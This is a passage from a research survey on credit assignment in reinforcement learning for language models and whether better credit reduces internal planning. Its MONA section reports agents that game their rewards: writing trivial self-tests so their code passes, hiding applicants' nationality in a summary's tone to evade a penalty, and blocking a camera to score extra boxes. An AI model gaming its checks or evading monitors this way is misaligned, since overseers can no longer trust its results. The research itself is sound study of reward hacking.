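The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The first two answers open with the same sum, which breaks the rule. GRPO makes that sum more likely because of the first answer and less likely because of the second. The third answer contains the idea that solves the puzzle, but GRPO makes that idea less likely. Over many answers these errors cancel, as the apples did in the orchard, because useful ideas appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. If all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

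DeepSeek gave up the value function partly because its model searches as it reasons. A value model would have to predict from a partial answer whether the final result will be right, which is harder when the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a test with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual setting of λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1. At 0.95, an outcome 1,000 tokens away has a direct weight of only about $10^{-22}$ in a token's credit, so nearly all the credit has to come through the value estimates. At 1, each token receives the actual outcome minus an estimate, so a poor estimate does less harm.

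### Longer answers with more second thoughts

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's first-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer. DeepSeek counted uses of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. Some of that increase may be due only to the longer answers.

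The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this sudden increase an "aha moment". But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. This change in the training settings may therefore explain part of the apparent "aha moment".

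Reflective words such as "wait" don't prove that a model is searching, because it could write them out of habit and carry on as before. The first Countdown answer above does meet Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, since it forms a sequence of operations, checks where it leads and changes course as a result. Experiments that change the text give better evidence of search than counts of reflective words.

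Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran such experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy that they trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, training raised first-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, average answer length from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens, and uses of "Wait" from 0.3 to 5.7 per answer. They then had the untrained model write the answers, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. The answers also became almost as long as the trained model's, so these replacements changed how the untrained model continued.

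Every borrowed answer began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Just forcing the untrained model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 percentage points of accuracy, which inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce. The benefit came from changing direction at the right place, so the presence of such words alone is a poor measure of search.

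Training lengthened the search within each answer but made the model's answers to the same problem less varied. In 16 answers to a problem, the trained model used 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the untrained model. With 256 attempts per problem, the model that borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the problems and the fully trained one solved 61.4%.

### What the model could do before the reward

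The evidence mostly favours the view that pretraining creates search and outcome-only reward just makes it more common, at least for the words and moves that make up search. If the reward created search, a pretrained model should show little of it.

Some of the reflection in chains of thought comes from pretraining alone. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that partly trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model, pointed out their own errors more often as pretraining went on. They could point out errors long before they could correct them. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a pretrained model reflected on its own work about 0.6% of the time on a set of 500 competition problems, far less often than models that had learned from the outputs of RL-trained models.

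The pretrained model's activations already contain something that corresponds to backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computed a direction for it from a base model and another from a reasoning model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical. Adding either one made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither made the base model do so. Fine-tuning seems to have put an existing representation to a new use. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) builds on the same idea with a hybrid in which the base model writes and signals from the reasoning model determine when to switch on each kind of reasoning.

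Gandhi and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviours before training affect what reinforcement learning can achieve. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown in the same way, with 250 steps of PPO. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its work, backtracked, set subgoals and reasoned backwards from the target much more often than Llama did. At around step 30, Qwen's accuracy and answer length rose sharply, and it began to check and backtrack more. Llama did little of either throughout training.

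The researchers then gave Llama examples of these behaviours, written by another language model, before the reinforcement learning began, and Llama learned as well as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with right answers, provided they showed the behaviours. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or one padded with placeholder tokens to the same length, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help. When Llama had seen examples of all four behaviours, training with the right-or-wrong reward strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

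Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "too high" and simply tried one combination after another until it found the right one. A count of explicit checks would have fallen, even though the model was still searching.

The measurements supporting emergence are weaker. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checking itself, backtracking and correcting errors after training with PPO alone. These are three selected examples from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so they don't show how often it did the same before PPO. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) similarly criticizes a report that self-checking emerged at the trillion-parameter scale, because the report did not give the base model's rate. The 2026 paper traces "wait" through one model's pretraining to the point where the word entered, and follows reinforcement learning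 from base models with and without it. At the rates measured, a well-known example of "wait a moment" appearing during training was an isolated case.

Pretraining data now also contains other models' reasoning. DeepSeek says its base model saw a large amount of mathematical and programming text, and that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A habit that a base model seems to have without reinforcement learning may therefore come from an earlier model that acquired it through reinforcement learning. The reward still matters, because a model that reflects in 0.6% of cases is barely searching. The reward makes search frequent and teaches the model when it helps, and even credit assignment as crude as GRPO's is enough for that.

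### Restarting the answer to find the step that mattered

Reinforcement learning on text has an advantage over most other tasks, because an agent can return to any earlier state by feeding the model the first part of its answer again. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this to replace PPO's value network with direct estimates:

1. The model writes an answer, and the algorithm divides it into reasoning steps.
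2. From the start of each step, the model writes $K$ fresh continuations, with $K = 9$ by default.
3. The share of these that end in the right answer is the estimated value of that point.
4. The credit for a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that credit.
5. The algorithm discards the continuations and updates the model on the original answer only.

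Suppose that, in the first Countdown answer, the chances of reaching 32 correctly are as follows.

| Part of the answer | Chance of success afterwards | Step credit | GRPO credit, before division by 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | | |
| 25 + 3 + 4 = 32 | 10% | −0.15 | +0.75 |
| But that leaves out 30. Wait, | 50% | +0.40 | +0.75 |
| 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8 | 95% | +0.45 | +0.75 |
| 8 × 4 = 32 | 100% | +0.05 | +0.75 |

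The step credits add up to 0.75, just as RUDDER's differences between Q-values add up to the return. GRPO gives the whole 0.75 to each token. Exact step credit would discourage the false start and strongly encourage the recovery, so it would not penalise backtracking as such, but it would reduce the mistakes that make backtracking necessary. A detour that ruled out a tempting idea would earn credit if it raised the model's chance of success.

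The estimates from nine continuations are rough, with a standard error of about 17 percentage points when the true chance is 50%. But they are unbiased, while Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the value network's estimates were biased. They tested both methods with DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, taking the average over 256 continuations as the true value. The value network's estimate was within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time, against 70% to 90% for VinePPO. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the network did little better than chance for most of training. Its estimates also got worse towards the end of an answer, perhaps because early steps resemble one another and later ones are more varied.

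VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO with two models on two sets of maths problems. Each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and about two-thirds for the larger, because it needed far fewer updates. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy each time and shortened the total training time.

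Estimating credit this way is a search during training. For a ten-step answer, VinePPO generates about 90 extra continuations, each starting from a point the model reached, and scores them by their final outcomes. Early Go programs evaluated positions in much the same way, by playing games out to the end. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that VinePPO is not a tree search, because the continuations are used only to estimate values, not to choose what the model writes. Like the replays in the Shapley method, the continuations are a form of planning during training.

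### Cheaper estimates of the same quantity

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, which covers 69 papers up to July 2026, sorts the methods by the size of the unit that receives credit. Estimating credit token by token takes the most computation. SPO splits the reasoning into segments at the points where it moves from one subproblem to the next, and compares the outcomes of answers that share the same text up to a given segment. TEMPO branches the answer into a tree at points where the model could have continued differently, and passes the results at the ends of the branches back towards the root. SPRO removes one step at a time and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes. The survey reports that this made training 3.4 times as efficient as GRPO.

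A process reward model is a network that scores each step of the reasoning. Math-Shepherd trains one by sampling several continuations from every step and labeling the step good if enough of them succeed. The trained scorer then replaces the continuations, so it is an amortized version of VinePPO's search. However, the model trained on these scores can learn to exploit the scorer's errors by writing steps that score well without helping. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and credit depends on their sum, which is 2.0. Adding two harmless steps at 0.9 raises the sum to 3.8. PURE uses the lowest score instead, which stays at 0.2 however much padding the model adds. This would penalize a model that tries a bad idea and then corrects it, if the scorer gives the abandoned attempt a low score.

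*TPPO* (October 2026) returns to a learned value function. To assign credit without extra continuations or step-by-step supervision, it tries to improve how that function learns.

No paper settles whether a fixed amount of computation is better used to generate more answers with crude credit or fewer answers with precise credit. The survey predicts that precise credit will help more as tasks get longer.

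### What step-level credit does to the reasoning

Accuracy is the usual measure in this work, and the results are mixed. VinePPO's gains came from rewarding the outcome alone and estimating values by sampling. Directly rewarding steps has been less reliable. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many process rewards, including scores from a language model, rules for checking intermediate values and measures of uncertainty. None gave a useful learning signal across three model sizes and two datasets, and rewards that looked plausible for one kind of problem did not carry over to another.

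Process rewards can lengthen or shorten a model's reasoning, depending on the details of the reward formula. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes both effects. When the reward combined the average step score (40%) with the final verdict (60%), the number of steps rose steadily through training. When a different method divided the step rewards by the number of steps and had no separate penalty on step count, the model collapsed to single-step solutions. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) scored each sentence on whether the source text supported it, but the model produced correct sentences that added no information, so the researchers had to add a penalty for them.

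Collapse can have causes other than step-level credit. In *ExpRL* (2026), a model trained with process rewards went from writing several step markers per answer to writing few or none. A related model trained with the same kind of reward, but without a limit that clipped long answers, kept a wide spread of step counts. *ExpRL* attributes the collapse to the length limit.

Some rewards would suppress exploration by design. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares outcome rewards with a process reward equal to the share of steps that are correct, and subtracts a penalty if the answer has more than one and a half times as many steps as the reference solution. If the scorer counts a false start as an incorrect step, the first Countdown answer would earn less than one that went straight to 8 × 4. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses credit to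 shorten answers. It measures how much each step raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer, then divides a length penalty among the steps so that those that raise it less bear more. A dead end usually raises the probability very little, so it would bear more of the penalty even if it had been reasonable to try.

These studies count steps or tokens, but a model can write fewer steps without searching less, as Qwen's silent trial and error on Countdown suggests. No one appears to have trained the same model once with uniform credit and once with accurate step-level credit, then compared how often it backtracked, checked its work or tried alternatives. Such a comparison could use the method from *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), which varied the reward for length and used a language model to track the shares of backtracking, verification,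 enumeration and subgoal-setting as the model's answers got shorter. Without that comparison, it is unknown whether GRPO's uniform credit, which rewards a false start as much as the recovery from it, is one reason that chains of thought grow so long.

### Credit when the text acts on the world

When a language model browses websites or edits code, one task can take 100 turns with the environment and hundreds of thousands of tokens. Uniform credit works less well on these tasks. The survey describes an "echo trap" that one group observed, in which agents trained on a single reward per episode settled into repeating the same actions.

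Restarting from the middle is also harder, because a program can feed a model half an answer again but can't return a live website to an earlier state. The survey includes a proof that records of what an agent saw and did may not even reveal whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a website is busy half the time, but the agent can't see when. The agent happens to retry its request exactly when the site is busy, and every task succeeds. Perhaps a busy site needs a retry and an idle one isn't harmed by it, so always retrying would succeed twice as often as never retrying. But the record would be the same if the first request always worked and retrying on an idle site ruined the task. Distinguishing these cases requires trying the other action in the same hidden state.

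Methods for agents get round this in several ways:

- **GiGPO** looks for different attempts that passed through the same state, and compares how the actions taken there turned out. It needs no separate value model.
- **AgentPRM** trains a critic for whole turns by TD learning, which avoids rerunning the environment. Its developers report eight times the sample efficiency of training on sampled continuations.
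- **SWEET-RL** gives the critic information that the agent doesn't have, such as the correct answer, and deletes nothing from the agent's own view.
- **HCAPO** applies hindsight by having a language model read the finished episode and write alternative continuations for each turn, which it never runs.

HCAPO's credit, like C3's, therefore depends on the language model that imagines the alternatives.

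Another option is to give the agent fewer decisions that need credit. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate agents that visited coloured locations in a set order, in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. A second network then learned to steer the first one's activations for long stretches, each taking the agent toward one location. Reinforcement learning over these stretches solved new tasks with sparse reward, while ordinary reinforcement learning over single actions failed. The shorter sequence of choices made both exploration and credit assignment easier. The researchers have shown this only in these simulated settings. If the method also worked for language, a model would explore by choosing among activations instead of words, which would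 make its exploration harder to read.

Researchers can measure credit directly when an environment can be reset exactly. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemCredit* for the notes an agent keeps about earlier events. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, they restored the same state twice, showed the agent a note in one run and withheld it in the other, and compared the results. The note made no difference in 86.9% of 1,041 such tests. Notes mattered most after something had gone wrong. Whether a note helped was almost uncorrelated with how closely its subject matched the current situation (a correlation of −0.011).

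They then trained a small model to predict these credits and used it to choose which notes the agent sees. With 500 tokens of notes, the same agent completed 86.6% of tasks within 50 steps, compared with 65.7% when a standard text search chose the notes. Unlike RUDDER's predictor or the hindsight classifiers, this credit model is still used after training, when it replaces thousands of replays that would be impractical to run while the agent acts.

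## Does better credit assignment reduce internal search?

Some credit assignment methods search during training, as VinePPO does by sampling continuations, while others, such as eligibility traces, do not. Whether a method searches during training does not show whether the trained network searches when it acts. Better credit assignment could make internal search unnecessary, move it somewhere else, or make no difference. It could also increase internal search by making it possible to train networks on longer and harder tasks.

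### Rewards that make lookahead unnecessary

The case for removal rests on a special choice of reward shaping. Suppose a designer knew the optimal values $V^*$ and used them as the potential. The reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ would become

$$r' = r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

On average this equals $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where $Q^*$ is the best return available after taking action $a$. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so an agent that maximized only its next reward would act optimally over the whole episode. In the key task, without discounting, taking the key would give a reward of 257.5 − 257.5 = 0, and leaving it would give 247.5 − 257.5 = −10. The apples affect neither number, so the agent could learn the right choice by trying each once, instead of over about a hundred episodes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar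 result for an agent whose reward is the immediate reward plus the optimal value of the next state.

One argument for expecting internal search is that a network could set itself intermediate goals to make up for slow feedback from training. When better credit assignment provides immediate rewards, the network only has to learn which action fits each situation.

But the rewards have to be in the right places. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent has to remember where it went wrong. An agent with a RetNet memory succeeded 16% of the time when rewarded only for success, and 75% of the time with an extra 0.1 for each step of progress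 along the path. When it was rewarded just as often for re-entering known squares, it succeeded 7% of the time. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) likewise argues that the share of transitions with a reward is not, by itself, a reliable guide to a task's difficulty. Neither paper shows whether well-placed rewards reduce search, and Malegaonkar and colleagues measured only success.

The argument that better credit assignment removes the need for internal search is convincing for a task that never changes. In Sokoban, a network with perfect credit for its past pushes would still have to work out the right push on a new level. The chess transformer trained on Stockfish's labels had nearly ideal credit for every move, but over whole games it was still weaker than AlphaZero with search.

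### Search that moves somewhere else

Value iteration can compute the shaping formula's optimal values in the key task, and a puzzle solver could compute them in Sokoban, but both do the lookahead that the trained agent then skips. This supports the relocation view, in which search moves into training and the total amount need not fall. VinePPO's continuations and the Shapley method's replays are examples of search done during training. A learned credit model might also do some of the search, since RUDDER's model has to predict partway through an episode how it will end.

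A language model can move its search into the text it generates. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) formalizes this as a thought MDP, in which an agent learns to think because thinking changes its internal state in ways that improve its eventual choice of action. Ordinary credit assignment can then reinforce search like any other useful sequence of actions.

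Experiments on the length of reasoning might seem to test relocation. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) multiplied the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens. On a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B's average answer length fell from 217.6 to 170.1 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On problems from a 2023 American competition, Phi-4's answers shortened from 1,134 to 716 tokens while its accuracy rose from 51% to 61%. Too strong a discount lowered accuracy.

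The discount in this experiment penalizes length, but GRPO still gives every token in an answer the same credit, so no step gets more accurate credit than before. *R2-Write* (2026) did reward the process, specifically good reflection and revision in writing tasks, and the model's reasoning became 20% shorter without losing the gains from training. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* warns that process feedback can also make reasoning too long unless the reward includes some limit on the whole answer. In all these cases, a shorter text could mean that the model searched less, wrote the same search more briefly, or did more of it in its activations. Distinguishing these would require measuring both the text and the activations.

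### Search that depends on the task and the network

The case for treating credit assignment and internal search as independent is that credit assignment affects what a network can learn, while the variety of the problems and the network's architecture determine whether it learns to search. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, in which the best amount of internal search is the $x$ that maximises $(P - f(x))/N + x$, gives this some support. If better credit assignment increases $P$, the amount of selection that training can apply, it adds the same amount to the expression for every $x$, so the best $x$ stays the same. The best $x$ depends on $N$, the number of distinct situations, and on $f(x)$, the selection needed to produce a network that does that much search, which depends partly on the architecture. The exception is when $f(x)$ is greater than $P$ at the best $x$, so training is too weak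 to produce that much search. Increasing $P$ then leads to more search.

In the toy model, better credit assignment never reduces search, but the model leaves out one way it could. Accurate credit might produce habits that carry over better from one situation to another, so fewer situations would need separate handling. This would have to happen on a large scale to eliminate search.

Some observations fit the view that credit assignment and internal search are independent. For example, an ordinary LSTM learned Sokoban from the same kind of credit as the DRC agents but didn't benefit from time to think. The foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues developed planning-like behaviour in new arenas although they got a reward at every step. This is only weak evidence against the idea that frequent reward prevents planning, because the behaviour may not have come from comparing routes.

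A network's size also seems to affect whether it plans. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the sentences that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the internal features that represented the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. But the plan covered only a word or two, and even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. These results don't rule out an effect of credit assignment.

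### Longer tasks that become trainable

Better credit could also increase search, because a network can't learn to search in a task where training gives it no usable signal. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models that answer by generating video, using a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle and 0 for failing. On mazes, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it went from 2.4% to 2.5%. The model solved FlowFree so rarely that the reward carried almost no information. To address this, the paper used partial credit for intermediate properties of a solution.

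If the difficult tasks are also the ones where search helps, a credit assignment method that makes them learnable will produce networks that search, whereas a worse method would produce networks that fail. On tasks that both methods can learn, how much a network searches could still be independent of the method used to train it.

The four answers lead to different predictions about signs of planning, such as whether networks do better with more thinking time and whether editing their plans changes their behaviour. The table covers networks trained on new levels.

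| Answer | Planning signatures as credit improves | Search elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Fall, even when the agents score the same | No increase |
| Relocation | Fall, even when the agents score the same | Increases in the credit model, the training rollouts or the text |
| Independence | Stay the same when the agents score the same | No consistent change |
| Increase | Rise, mainly on tasks that poor credit cannot teach | No consistent change |

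### What researchers have varied and measured

No experiment appears to have varied the credit method, reward density, discount or λ in a reinforcement learner and then measured planning inside the network. Studies that vary training tend to report only scores. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tested agents foraging in a grid with clustered or spread-out rewards. As the rewards spread out, the best discount factor rose from 0.938, an effective horizon of about 16 steps, to 0.969, or about 32 steps, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agents with longer horizons planned. The Sokoban studies looked inside the network but did not vary credit assignment on its own.

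The closest experiment used supervised learning. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked why a transformer computes things at one token that are useful at later ones. In normal training, an error in predicting a later token also changes the earlier computations that the prediction used. Wu and colleagues blocked these updates in what they call myopic training, so each token's computation learned only from its own prediction.

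They first built a task that requires preparing for later positions. At each position the network receives a random number $x_n$ and, in some cases, has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A small network can do this if it computes and stores each sine when the number arrives, although the sine isn't useful until later. Normally trained networks learned to do this and had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the sum was needed. Myopic networks had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, close to the 1.26 of a network that always outputs zero.

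On ordinary text, a model the size of GPT-2 had a loss of 3.40 with myopic training, only slightly worse than 3.28 with normal training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Most of what the model computed that was useful for later tokens was therefore also useful for predicting the next one. In tests with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between myopic and normal training grew with model size.

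So credit from later outputs can lead a network to compute values in advance, which counts against the idea that better credit always reduces internal computation. But storing a sine is not search, because the network doesn't compare alternatives. The experiment also changed how credit flows through the network, not how it flows from a reward to earlier actions.

### Cutting off credit between actions

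Farquhar and colleagues cut off credit between actions and looked at what the agents did, which is the reverse of the experiment one would want for this question. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early action that looks harmless sets up a later payoff.

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains each action only on its immediate reward, as with a discount factor of 0. Part of that reward is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer makes without seeing what follows. Foresight therefore comes from the overseer instead of from credit for outcomes.

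In the first of three environments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then earned a reward for writing code that passed its own tests. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the separate tests.

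In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Each decision earned 1 or −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same facts more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its reward fell sharply when the researchers changed the stated nationality. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

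In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could block the camera with one box and then push in both. With MONA and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box. As the researchers let credit reach further back, it blocked the camera more often. When they added noise to the approval, credit had to reach further back for the agent to do the task well, but at some settings it still did well without blocking the camera.

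MONA agents get less measured reward, and they can't learn good strategies that the overseer would not recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players at the time. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that checks for the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

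Using outcomes to compute the approval brought the hacking back. In the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the episode and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. VinePPO also estimates a step's credit from simulated continuations, so it would probably credit the first step of such a hack.

These results concern the strategies agents learn, not whether they search internally. The agent in the main camera experiment was a table of values computed by value iteration. It had no network in which to search, but with a long enough horizon it learned the many-step strategy of blocking the camera. Credit assignment over long delays can therefore teach harmful long-term strategies to an agent that never looks ahead.

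MONA also does not prevent internal search. A language model can search within a single step, and the steps in these experiments could be up to 4,096 tokens long. Searching for the action that wins the most approval would still earn reward. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained this way can still have a policy that works over long periods, just as a language model trained to predict the next token can write a coherent paragraph. They did not look for plans in the networks or give the agents extra time to think.

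### An experiment that could decide

Sokoban is a good place for a direct test, because researchers have already found plans in networks that play it. All the agents would use the same DRC(3,3) network and the same discount factor, say 0.97. The only reward would be 1 for finishing a level. The agents would differ in how they assigned credit:

| Credit method | Purpose |
|---|---|
| One-step TD learning | Credit that moves back slowly |
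| λ-returns with λ = 0.97 | The usual method in earlier Sokoban studies |
| Monte Carlo returns | No bootstrapping, but a lot of noise |
| Redistribution by a learned return predictor | The best credit available without a solver |
| Ideal redistribution from the true optimal values | The upper limit |
| Redistribution to random steps | Equally frequent rewards in the wrong places |

A solver would compute $V^*$ for each level to produce the ideal redistribution. A level with 30 floor squares and four boxes has at most about 710,000 arrangements of boxes and agent, few enough to solve exactly. If the shortest solution takes $d$ moves, $V^*$ is $0.97^{d-1}$. With ten moves left, the shaping formula gives a reward of 0 for a move along a shortest solution, about −0.045 for a step away from it, and −0.76 for a push that makes the level unsolvable. Training would use only this immediate reward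 for each move.

Half the agents with each method would train on the same hundred levels throughout, and the other half would get a new level in every episode. Stored habits are enough for the fixed levels, so all four answers predict little planning there. Their predictions differ on the new levels.

The most serious confound is that an agent that fails to learn also shows no planning. If the one-step TD agent solved 3% of the levels and the ideal-credit agent solved 90%, the TD agent's lack of plans would show only that it had not learned the game. The researchers should therefore save each network many times during training and compare networks that solve the same share of levels, such as 50%, 70% and 90%. A curriculum starting with one box next to its target would help the weaker methods find some reward.

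Matching agents by score creates a different problem, because a network that takes longer to reach 70% has also trained for longer. In the network of Taufeeque and colleagues, the connections that make one route suppress another appeared abruptly at about 19 million of 2,000 million training steps. One of two agents with the same score could have gone through such a change and the other not. A comparison after equal amounts of experience is also needed, and it is the one that could show an increase in search, because it includes levels that an agent with poor credit assignment never learns to solve.

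A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme at the end of a line of verse from the activations of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information to write the next line. Probes may also do better on an agent with regular habits than on an erratic one. Better evidence comes from editing the plan, as Bush and colleagues did, and comparing the effects with those of random edits.

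Giving agents extra time to think before acting tests for internal search from behaviour alone, but the gains are small. Suppose two agents each solve about 90% of levels, and their gains from thinking time differ by two percentage points. If each of the four solve rates were measured on separate levels, it would take about 3,600 levels per rate for that difference to be two standard errors from zero. Using the same levels with and without the pause would reduce that number. Repeated training runs would still be necessary, because networks trained from different starting points can differ by more than two points.

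All the agents have to use the same discount, because changing it alters credit, which solutions are best, and how much an agent loses by pausing to think. The credit models should also share no weights with the policy, so that training them does not shape it.

If the ideal-credit agents planned less at the same score, that result wouldn't show whether the search had been removed or relocated. The solver has already searched every level exhaustively, so in that condition the search has moved by construction. If the policies of the agents with the learned return predictor also planned less, the researchers could distinguish removal from relocation by running the same probes and edits on the predictor. Finding plans there would favour relocation, and finding none would favour removal.
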